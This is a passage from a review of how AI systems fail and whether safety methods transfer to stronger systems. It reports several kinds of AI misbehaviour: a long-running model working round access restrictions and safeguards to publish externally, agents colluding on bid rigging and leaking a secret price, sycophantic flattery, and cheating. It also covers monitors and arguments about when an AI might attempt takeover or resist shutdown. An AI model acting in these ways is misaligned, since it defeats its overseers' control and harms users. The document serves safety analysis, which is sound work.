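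MAST's poor coverage is mainly due to its scope. It describes how cooperating agents behave, so it is of little use when a web service is offline. Breakdowns of outside tools and APIs alone could account for about two fifths of the unmatched GitHub records. MAST's age has little to do with it, since Cemri and colleagues released MAST in March 2025 and Li's GitHub searches ended between May and August of that year.

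Li's catalogue covered nearly all the failures in papers published up to 15 months later, while MAST covered little more than a third of the GitHub failures from roughly its own period. Coverage seems to depend more on whether the new failures come from similar systems and sources than on how much time has passed. The hold-out is good evidence that researchers kept describing similar failures, but weak evidence about how a system will fail under new conditions.

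Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied one such condition in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, where agents act for different people or companies. For example, one agent may buy and another sell, each with its own private documents and instructions. They recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, sorted the failures into 20 types, and compared these types with MAST.

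| Relation to MAST | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially the same | 5 | Filing work before another agent has replied |
| Similar but more acute | 6 | Treating another agent's report of evidence as the evidence |
| Changed in meaning | 2 | Telling another agent something private |
| No counterpart | 7 | Colluding with other agents against the rules |

MAST anticipated 13 of the 20 types on a generous reading and five on a strict one. Both figures count types, so they don't show what percentage of the failures MAST would cover.

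The types that changed in meaning are the hardest to use for forecasting. MAST treats withholding information as a failure because its agents work for the same person, but in a negotiation an agent often has a duty to withhold information. One seller's agent was told to keep its lowest acceptable price of $350,000 secret, but included it in a message confirming the agreed terms to the buyer's agent. Training agents to share more, to fix the failure that MAST describes, might have made this disclosure more likely.

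Shekkizhar and colleagues also argue that three MAST failure types don't arise when each agent keeps its own record of the conversation. One of the three is the repetition of steps, the most common type in MAST. But they describe teams caught in endless rounds of questions, which someone else might well have labelled as repetition.

Some of the new types, such as leaked secrets and collusion, were foreseeable to anyone who knew that agents would soon bargain for different owners. It is harder to predict how often agents will collude. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' examples of collusion, the instructions encouraged buyers to cooperate. Agents using Codex and Cursor cooperated, while agents based on two Claude models refused, and one of them explained that the plan amounted to bid rigging.

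Other new types of failure were less obvious. Agents could look up which other agents were available, but they often contacted one only if the task said that agent had a missing document. Some reported that a document had "not been provided" when another agent on the list had it. No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

### Why coverage says nothing about harm

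None of these tests measures severity. Li's GitHub records include nearly as many cases of unsafe code execution (62) as of badly formatted input (65), but unsafe code can destroy data, while badly formatted input may only require the user to try again.

The hold-out also doesn't show whether its one unmatched failure did more harm than the others. There is rarely enough information to tell, because papers and bug reports describe what went wrong in far more detail than the harm it caused.

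An automatic score can miss harm. In the negotiation where the seller's agent revealed its lowest price, both sides filed matching records and the run received a perfect outcome score. A catalogue compiled only from runs that failed their tests would have left out this failure.

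## Failures that appeared only in deployment

Some failures first appear in deployment, where a model handles far more requests than any test contains, on hardware that wears out and under software that engineers keep changing. The evidence about these failures comes mostly from companies' incident logs, public status pages and a few developers' accounts of what went wrong.

### Incidents in language-model services

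Microsoft staff and interns have published two studies of the company's incident logs. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers June 2020 to February 2024. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025.

| Root cause, 2020–2024 | Share | Root cause, 2025 | Share |
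|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Inference engine | 60% |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Infrastructure | 20% |
| Bug in code | 21.5% | Model configuration | 16% |
| Customer's misuse | 14.1% | Operations | 4% |
| Operator's mistake | 12.7% | | |

The inference engine is the program that loads a model's weights and runs users' requests. Its appearance as a large new category is not evidence that the causes of incidents changed, because the two lists classify incidents differently. "Inference engine" names the part that failed, while "bug in code" names the kind of mistake. The 2020–2024 scheme could have put an engine timeout under infrastructure, configuration or code.

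Engineers often restored a service without repairing the fault. Bugs in code caused 21.5% of the serious incidents in the earlier study, but code changes resolved only 7.6% of the serious incidents. Rolling back to an older version is quicker than changing the code, and it works without a diagnosis if a recent change caused the problem.

People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Chen and colleagues point out that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that engineers had adapted many of the monitors from older kinds of service. In the 2025 study, monitors detected 74% of incidents before customers reported them. That may be an improvement, but the 2025 figure covers only serious incidents on one platform, while the earlier figure includes minor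 ones.

The 2025 study also misses bad answers that a server returns with the code for success. All 156 incidents appear in its breakdown of HTTP error codes, the standard numbers a server sends when it can't fulfil a request. The earlier study had a class for bad answers, called response quality degradation, which made up 10.7% of serious incidents.

Outsiders have little information about what causes these failures. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers 542 incident reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had published by August 2024. Only 33 of them (6%) included a later explanation. In one ChatGPT outage that OpenAI did document fully, engineers took 2 hours 43 minutes to find the problem and ten minutes to fix it.

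Chu and colleagues also give the industry's formula for availability, which counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes of full outage and does not measure whether answers are correct. By that formula, ChatGPT was available about 99.7% of the time between February 2023 and August 2024.

Users' complaints provide evidence of failures that doesn't depend on what a company chooses to publish. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports the analytics firm Ookla's count of days when complaints about an AI app exceeded ten times their usual level. Across four apps, the count rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Some of the increase may come from user growth, because a service with more users gets more complaints about the same fault.

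People who run open models on their own machines have similar trouble. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures that such users reported and traced most of the difficulty to the environment, configuration and deployment rather than to flaws in the models.

### Failures that set off no alarm

*FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a silent fault in a gateway, a program that passes requests on to models from several companies. Two processes sometimes handled the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added a new turn and saved the result, and the second save erased the turn the first had added. The model then answered without part of the conversation, but every request returned a success code. Pandey and Singh noticed only because they happened to be testing how consistently models behave over a long conversation.

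This is a timing fault, a type IBM had added to its list by 1992. Anyone planning to run several processes on one conversation could have expected it. But knowing the type would not have helped an operator notice the fault, because the usual monitors measure speed and record error codes.

Pandey and Singh conclude that the most severe failures in gateways are silent. Their catalogue has only five entries. Two are silent, and one of the other three could lock a customer out permanently. They left severity out of their scheme because they believe it depends almost entirely on how easily a failure can be detected. A silent failure can do harm for longer, but severity also depends on how much harm a failure does per hour, which may be greater for one that is easily detected.

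*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports that 53% of 36 incidents with verifiable public sources were silent, meaning that people discovered them only through a complaint, an audit or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. With so few incidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 68%. The 53% figure is probably too high for incidents in general, because many of the cases came from court documents and regulatory filings, and failures caught within minutes rarely reach a court.

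Bajaj also separates failures that no available measurement could have revealed from failures that a known check would have detected if anyone had installed it. The second group is easier to deal with and includes at least the first of three well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026.

### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

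OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that by Sunday 27 April staff could see that the behaviour was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes to training that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

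Earlier work had named this class of failure. Approval is a proxy for a good answer, and in 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how a language model's real quality can fall while its proxy score keeps rising. OpenAI's staff had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it.

Sycophancy was a known problem, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for it. The model did well on the other evaluations, though some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because a small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it.

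The trial with users was a poor check on this fault because it measured approval, through thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that has learned to please people will do well on all of these, so the trial had the same error as the reward. Recruiting more users would have made the results more precise but would not have corrected that error. The expert testers' unease was statistically weaker evidence, but it was more independent of the reward.

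The harm also depended on a change in how people used ChatGPT. OpenAI says it was seeing more use for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. The same flattery would have mattered less if people had mainly asked for help with spreadsheets.

### Three bugs behind Claude's answers

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three separate faults in the systems that served the models. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

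Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's published dates for two of the bugs. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and became worse from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, so for about ten days a Sonnet 4 user could have encountered either bug. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company was still updating the list of affected models on 12 September, when it added Opus 3.

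The Microsoft study had a category for this kind of failure, "response quality degradation," in April 2025, four months before the complaints began. Chen and colleagues counted these failures, mentioned faulty GPUs that produced gibberish, and observed that users often report bad output before any monitor does. That is a good match for what happened to Claude. But the category covers almost anything that could make answers worse, so it would not have helped Anthropic's engineers decide where to look.

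Testing a model before release can't rule out faults that arise later in the servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that Claude ran on three hardware platforms and that its performance problems at first looked like normal variation. A good result on one platform is weak evidence about another.

Tests can miss a bug that affects only a small share of requests. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, and a bug cuts its accuracy to 40% on 1% of them. Its overall accuracy falls from 80% to 79.6%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points, so a drop of 0.4 points would be hard to detect. A tester would need about 40,000 questions for the drop to be twice as large as the typical chance variation.

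A check for one specific symptom needs much less data. If the same bug puts stray characters into 1% of answers, a program that looks for them has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 300 answers. A catalogue can help engineers choose which symptoms to look for, but it is less useful for a bug that makes answers slightly worse without an obvious symptom.

### A model that kept trying

The third case comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). OpenAI had trained a general-purpose model to work by itself for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When the company gave some of its staff limited, monitored access, the model took unwanted actions that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI then paused access.

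The new factor was the model's persistence. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for another way to reach its goal. On one task, its user had told it to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and after about an hour of trying, it got past the restrictions on outside access and published its work.

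OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it and used its method in later record-breaking entries. An outside release like this can't be fully undone. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a safeguard blocked it, the model found a workaround and wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was doing so.

Persistence makes a model more likely to get past a restriction, even if it is no better at any single attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a model that makes 100 independent attempts gets past the restriction in 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of runs, compared with 1% for a model that gives up after one. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model may learn from each failure, which would make the difference larger.

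A test that ends after ten minutes can't reveal a failure that takes an hour to appear. Researchers had also paid little attention to long runs. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and found that 105 mainly concerned behaviour in general and only 14 concerned how an agent holds up over time.

Older catalogues had classes for most of what the model did. Looking for other systems' solutions resembles o3's retrieval of the answer from the grading program, and MAST had a type for disobeying the task's specification. A strict reader might class the GitHub submission as a conflict between two sets of instructions. A coverage test would probably have found that the old catalogues covered these incidents, but OpenAI called them novel failures. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the kinds of action were familiar but the length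 of time a model would pursue them was new.

Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. OpenAI made its disclosure in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### Evaluations built from incidents

OpenAI used the failures it had observed to write new evaluations. These recreate, at full length, the situation in which a model misbehaved and test whether a revised model or a new safeguard does better. According to OpenAI, models that improved on these evaluations also behaved more safely in real use. That is some evidence that the evaluations, unlike the trial of GPT-4o, measured the right thing.

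Some of the incidents seem to have happened because the models became worse at remembering their instructions as runs grew longer. When the team trained them to remember, they stayed aligned for longer. This modestly supports the critic of *The Hot Mess of AI* who expected lost information to explain much of agents' erratic behaviour. But lost information can't explain the cases in which the model knew that it was working around a safeguard.

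OpenAI also built a monitor that follows an entire run. The older controls judged each action separately, so they could miss a series of individually acceptable actions that led to an unacceptable result. The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. The company restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

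The replay is encouraging but limited evidence. It tested the safeguards on the kind of case that had inspired them, so it was not a temporal hold-out. A model may also behave differently when replayed, because its output is partly random and engineers can't recreate the original conditions exactly. If it doesn't misbehave, the replay can't show whether the monitor would have caught the original failure.

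The severity ratings also warrant some caution. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine. Little harm resulted because the command timed out first, not because the model showed restraint, and the same action might be serious on another machine.

A repair can also fit the recorded incidents too closely. Training KataGo on known attacks protected it against those attacks but much less against new ones of the same type. An evaluation built from an incident is safest when its writers vary details such as the task, the restriction and when in the run the model meets that restriction. OpenAI also concludes that no fixed set of tests is enough, and gives this as a reason for releasing models gradually.

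### Failures too rare to show up in tests

The sycophancy and persistence cases were common enough for people to notice within days or weeks. Other failures may be so rare that a reasonable number of tests will almost certainly miss them. If a failure has probability p on each use, the chance that n independent tests show it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A failure that happens once in a million uses has about a 1% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 tests. A billion uses would produce about 1,000 such failures.

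| Failure rate | Chance that 10,000 tests show it | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 300 million | 10 |

The third column is close to 3/p. Similarly, if n tests show no failure, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. A developer who runs 10,000 tests without a failure can therefore rule out rates above about 3 in 10,000, but that rate would still produce 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the tester recognises a failure. The second assumption did not hold in the GPT-4o trial.

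### Forecasting from small tests

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a question that a model refuses 9,999 times may still get a harmful answer on the next attempt. A single test shows only whether the model failed that time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each question by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that the model will give a bad answer to it.

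Researchers can measure the chance of a harmful output in two ways. For a particular harmful sentence, they can calculate the chance directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. For harmful answers in general, they have to ask the model the same question many times and count the harmful answers, which takes much more computation.

Most of the danger usually comes from the few questions with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of questions will tend to include worse ones. Let Q(n) be the level that only one question in n reaches, which is roughly the elicitation probability of the worst of n questions. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows a power law:

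−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

The method estimates the constants C and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set, then applies the formula to a larger n. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in 100 years from a shorter record. The table uses base-10 logarithms and invented values, C = 13.5 and k = 0.176.

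| Number of questions | −log Q(n) | Chance that the worst question gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.8 | 1 in 60 |

A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no harmful answer. But the trend in the probabilities would indicate that at least one of 100,000 questions would probably produce a harmful answer if asked a few dozen times.

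To test the method, the group had one Claude model write up to 100,000 questions asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of the questions to make forecasts for several Claude models, then compared those forecasts with the results for larger samples. When they used 900 questions to forecast the results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

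Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of the forecasts for the worst question were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. Most of these misses concern tiny probabilities, where a huge relative error makes little practical difference. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which could give developers false confidence, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

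A smaller and more realistic test counted any useful instructions as harmful. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst question would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with an average error of five percentage points. However, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do as an agent.

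Jones and colleagues never forecast beyond 1,000 times the size of their test set, because checking a longer forecast would have meant running millions or billions of questions. Going from 1,000 test questions to a billion uses is a million-fold increase. They expect the trend to continue, but a curve fitted to ten points could bend anywhere in that range. The forecasts also assume that later questions come from the same source as the test questions, while real attackers change their questions when the old ones fail.

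A developer must also decide in advance which behaviour to measure, so the method would probably not have prevented any of the three cases. Nobody was measuring sycophancy when OpenAI tested GPT-4o, Claude's bugs were in the servers, and the long-running model misbehaved in runs longer than its tests. The method is much better suited to a danger that developers can already describe, such as instructions for a particular weapon, if records of past use can supply realistic questions.

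## The dispute over rehearsing on weaker systems

Rehearsal means developing and testing safety methods on today's AI systems in order to be ready for stronger ones. Researchers disagree about whether it can work for systems that are able to do irreversible harm. The argument that it can has four premises:

- Continuity: capability rises in steps small enough that each new system resembles the last.
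- Warning: dangerous kinds of failure appear in weaker systems first, where people can notice and survive them.
- Transfer: a remedy that works on one system also works on the next, or fails there in a way that people can notice and survive.
- Time: developers can learn from each failure, and act on it, before the next system arrives.

If all four hold, developers can reach even very powerful systems through a series of small corrections. Rehearsal could teach something useful even if one fails. Critics mostly accept that rehearsal is useful, but they doubt that it would be enough.

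### New failures and old lessons

In 2022 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected future systems to have abilities and failures that current ones lack. But he also expected that researchers could run well-chosen experiments on current systems and learn lessons that would still hold for future ones.

To show that new things appear, he described four cases in which an increase in quantity led to a difference in kind. Cheaper storage made it practical for programs to learn from large collections of data; a gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. Faster computers later allowed deep neural networks to overtake simpler methods. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do so. In the fourth case, called grokking, a network got its training examples right after 1,000 steps but almost all new ones wrong,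 and it started to do well on new ones only after about 100,000 steps.

Steinhardt dated these shifts to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and inferred that trends would break more and more often. Four dates picked by one person are weak evidence of that, and he admitted that his list probably favoured recent events.

Steinhardt also gave examples of lessons that had lasted. Researchers discovered adversarial attacks on neural networks in 2013. The weakness persisted through two major changes in how networks learn, and the main partial remedy was still to train on examples of attacks. From about 2016, researchers found that a network needs fewer examples to learn a new task if it has first trained on a large, general dataset. Anyone who extended that trend far enough would have expected a system like GPT-3, one of the surprises on his other list.

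His other evidence came from biology. The phage group, a circle of biologists, studied viruses that infect bacteria, although some colleagues thought the viruses too simple to reveal much about complex organisms. The group discovered restriction enzymes, which became a foundation of genetic engineering. Jacques Monod studied the single-celled bacterium *E. coli* and worked out how genes regulate one another. The essentials of what he found also hold for humans, who have about 30 trillion cells.

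Steinhardt chose these examples in hindsight. People remember the phage group because its approach worked, and he did not count the findings about bacteria that turned out to be false of animals. The examples show that a lesson can apply to very different systems, but not how often this happens. One reader added that the phage group already knew a lot about humans and so knew what to look for. Aliens who had studied only *E. coli* might conclude that intelligent life on Earth reproduces by splitting in two.

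Steinhardt had anticipated part of this. He granted that all life shares an ancestry and that neural networks do not, but pointed out that the value of studying viruses was far from obvious at the time. He argued that findings carry over because of some underlying mechanism, which people often recognise only afterwards. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the biologists' success was inevitable, but it makes the problem of hindsight worse, because developers need to know in advance which of their findings will last. Steinhardt did propose a test that doesn't depend on hindsight, namely whether researchers would find, within five years, regularities in machine learning that survive repeated shifts of this kind.

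The Go programs discussed earlier support only part of his case. They remained vulnerable to adversarial attacks, as he expected, but the remedy of training them on known attacks gave poor protection against new ones.

Steinhardt also thought experiments had limits, because a system much smarter than people and set on deceiving them could interfere with the measurements. He thought developers would then be "fundamentally screwed" and that research should aim to avoid ever training such a system. In a 2023 talk, *Aligning Massive Models*, he tried to connect failures in the models of that time to those people feared in later systems.

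### Capability that outruns alignment

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that lessons from weaker systems would carry over to more capable ones. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted that some team's system would begin to work well far outside its training, mastering fields such as physics and bioengineering. He expected that its alignment, meaning the match between its aims and what people want, would not extend as far as its abilities. He called this moment the "sharp left turn".

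His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, but the apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. Humans became clever enough to understand what selection had favoured, but they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

Soares also argued that very different tasks all teach a system to reason accurately, because mistaken beliefs get in the way of almost any goal. He thought nothing similar pulls a system's goals towards the ones people prefer, since accurate reasoning serves every goal equally well. A system that is good at pursuing goals also has a reason to avoid being switched off, which works against any earlier training to accept it. He imagined a company that trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games, finds that this works,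 and concludes that alignment is easy. The AI then stops cooperating once it is capable enough to see what it would lose by obeying.

Steinhardt took an opposing view in his essays. He believed that a capable network in an unfamiliar situation has a fairly small set of sensible ways to extend what it has learned, and that doing what people want is one of them. If there were 1,000 equally plausible ways, picking out the right one would take only about ten yes-or-no answers, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But "do what people want" and "fool people into approving" can produce identical behaviour in training, so watching that behaviour doesn't reveal which one the network has learned. Steinhardt hoped that better tools for examining a network's internal workings would reveal it.

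The evolutionary analogy is weak support for such a large claim. It is a single case, and Soares accepts that human developers have a better chance than natural selection because they can foresee problems and adjust the training. The argument about accurate reasoning is stronger, and some evidence from language models supports it. OpenAI's o3 cheated even though it could recognise that users did not want it to, and in Anthropic's 2025 study good behaviour in conversations did not fully carry over to agent tasks. In both cases, though, people noticed the problem in a system too weak to do great harm, which is what supporters of rehearsal would expect.

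*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also presents the case that alignment generalises further than capability. It attributes the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems will have. This seems right, since a system's aims may drift a long way if it works alone for months without a supervisor to correct it. The review's conclusion is still mostly pessimistic.

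*What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale* recommends that researchers prioritize detailed reasoning about how a technique would work on much stronger systems over solving early versions of problems in existing ones. A commenter replied that both were necessary, but tentatively expected more from practical attempts to align models that already surpass people in some narrow field.

### What two laboratories assumed in 2025

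By 2025 two leading developers had published safety plans that relied on AI progress being continuous. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of that progress. In the discontinuous view, AI goes from toy problems to transforming society in one leap. Developers can only practise for that moment by treating current systems with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did when it first withheld GPT-2. In the continuous view, the first AI with general human-level ability is one in a long series of systems, and developers make each system safe by learning from the one before. OpenAI had moved from the first view to the second and concluded that releasing models gradually helps safety.

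OpenAI cautioned that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Such lessons might not transfer even if progress is perfectly smooth. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of the same year showed both the benefit and the drawback of learning from release, because people noticed the fault quickly but only after it had reached the public.

In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability rises fairly predictably with computation, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. (This is not the Shah who studied faults in agents.) If this holds, developers can prepare for the abilities they can foresee over the next few increases in scale, instead of needing methods that would work on an arbitrarily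 powerful system.

Supporters of rehearsing on weaker systems don't need capabilities to improve perfectly smoothly. They can tolerate surprises that are small, rare and narrow. A sudden gain in one skill is less dangerous than a sudden gain in all of them, because the system's other weaknesses still limit what it can do.

Shah and colleagues support the assumption with four claims. One is that large jumps have historically been rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve. Such work divides into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If they are alternative routes to progress, good and bad luck tend to average out. But a historical search that they cite did find several jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate.

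Supporters of rehearsing on weaker systems also claim that existing models improve smoothly on broad tests. In one study, researchers predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of its training computation. But in another, forecasts across a tenfold increase in computation were off by up to 20 percentage points, which is a large error for a safety plan.

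On narrow tasks, they accept that jumps occur but claim that a model almost never goes from guessing to over 90% in one step. One of the few exceptions they found was GPT-4's sudden success at hindsight neglect. Some apparent jumps come from the way a test is scored. Suppose an answer has ten parts and earns a mark only if all ten are right. If the parts are independent, the score is p¹⁰, where p is the accuracy on each part:

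| Accuracy on each part | Score for the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Progress that looked steady when a tester measured the parts of an answer would look like a leap if only whole answers were scored. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the whole answer is often what matters. A cyberattack with ten necessary steps does its damage only when all ten succeed. Shah and colleagues also warn that people may think of the smoother measure only after the leap has happened.

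Finally, they argue that specific stories about future jumps are unconvincing. The story they take most seriously involves a threshold, such as a level of coherent reasoning that makes many abilities useful at once. They answer that other technologies have thresholds too, but jumps in those technologies are still rare.

This is reasonably good evidence that average capability will not jump unless inputs do. It is much weaker evidence about failures, because ability can rise smoothly past the point where behaviour changes, as with Pan's traffic agents and the Prompt Injection task.

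### Why continuity is relative to inputs

Shah and colleagues make no assumption about progress per month or per year, because AI may come to do much of the research. Suppose each new level of capability takes 1,000 researcher-years of work. A thousand people would reach the next level in a year, or in about five weeks if AI multiplied their output by ten, or in less than four days if AI multiplied it by 100. In all three cases the levels are evenly spaced on a graph against research effort, but the last case looks like a jump on a graph against calendar time.

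To judge whether such acceleration is plausible, they use a model from economics. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers,

rate of improvement = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ/β is greater than 1, each improvement speeds up the next so much that growth is faster than exponential. An estimate from computer chess put the ratio at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value above 1 remains possible. The median estimate for several other kinds of software was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model leaves out the need to run experiments, which would slow progress, and the growth of computing power, which would speed it up.

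Continuity of this kind guarantees that there will be intermediate systems between today's and much stronger ones, but it doesn't guarantee developers enough time to learn from each. Google DeepMind proposes that AI also take on more of the safety work, so that preparation speeds up as AI development does. This helps only if developers can trust the AI doing the work, and rehearsing on weaker systems is partly meant to establish that trust.

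### One chance or many

Later in 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide the future into the time before an AI could kill everyone if it tried and the time after. They argue that developers have to work out their methods in the first period, while they can survive a mistake, and that these methods then have to succeed on the first attempt in the second period, because a failure would leave nobody to correct them.

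*More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the book, traces roughly the first two thirds of it to a story that circulated mostly between 2005 and 2008, in which an AI's abilities take off very fast. But the argument about before and after doesn't depend on that speed. Yudkowsky has replied to critics that methods must work in both conditions even if the change from one to the other is gradual. He and Soares can therefore accept that AI improves gradually and still reject the claim that methods developed on weaker systems will work on stronger ones.

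The book's online supplement illustrates the point with a colleague called Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first make him the mock dictator of a town, but his good behaviour there would be little evidence of how he would rule the country, because the townspeople are watching him and can still throw him out. With an AI, researchers might try to convince it that it had real power, or read its internal states to predict what it would do. The supplement objects that both methods depend on an untested theory of how the AI's mind works, and that its successor's mind may be different.

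Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, imagines in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) a series of AI systems that work first as interns, then as managers of other AI systems, then perhaps as mayors and provincial governors. He argues that for the book to be right, all of them must conceal their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which he considers very unlikely. He expects harmful failures to grow gradually over a long period, giving developers many opportunities to recover. He doesn't assume that they will take them, but he thinks that if humanity fails, it will have missed many chances.

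In the same discussion, another of Yudkowsky's critics observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so two settings can differ without the difference mattering. One reply is that the difference would matter to an AI with bad aims, because it would have far more to gain from disobedience once it could succeed. But this reply assumes the AI has bad aims, and doesn't show that good training on weaker systems would leave it with them.

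Several commenters argued that an AI with bad aims would wait to act on them, because causing moderate harm would get it shut down or more closely supervised. Barak replied that such an AI would have to care about nothing except taking over and regard a later model's success as its own. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether successive models share the same aims. If they do, each can wait. Otherwise, a model gains nothing by leaving the attempt to its successor, so it has a reason to act early, even at poor odds, and people would see failed attempts.

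Another commenter described how gradual change could produce sudden behaviour. Suppose an AI's chance of seizing control rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try once it believes the chance is 23%. Observers see 22 quiet days and then an attempt, even though the chance rose steadily throughout. A cautious company might convince the AI that its chance was five points higher than it really was. The AI would then make its attempt on day 18, when the true chance was 18%. The company would learn a great deal if the attempt failed, but few people would accept an 18% chance that it would succeed.

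### Growing in size or growing in probability

Barak expects failures to become larger over time. One reply was that the probability of a catastrophe may instead rise steadily while no intermediate disasters occur. The table uses invented numbers to compare the two patterns over five generations of AI.

| Generation | Growing in size: harm done | Growing in probability: chance of catastrophe | Chance of no catastrophe so far |
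|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 2 | $10 million | 1% | 98.9% |
| 3 | $100 million | 5% | 94.0% |
| 4 | $1 billion | 20% | 75.2% |
| 5 | $10 billion | 50% | 37.6% |

If failures grow in size, developers get a stronger warning each time. If they grow in probability, developers have a 94% chance of reaching the fourth generation without seeing a failure, and might reasonably conclude that their methods work. Both patterns are smooth, so evidence of continuity doesn't show which one is occurring. Barak said he was not sure he fully understood the objection, and repeated that he expected harm to climb exponentially well before any extinction.

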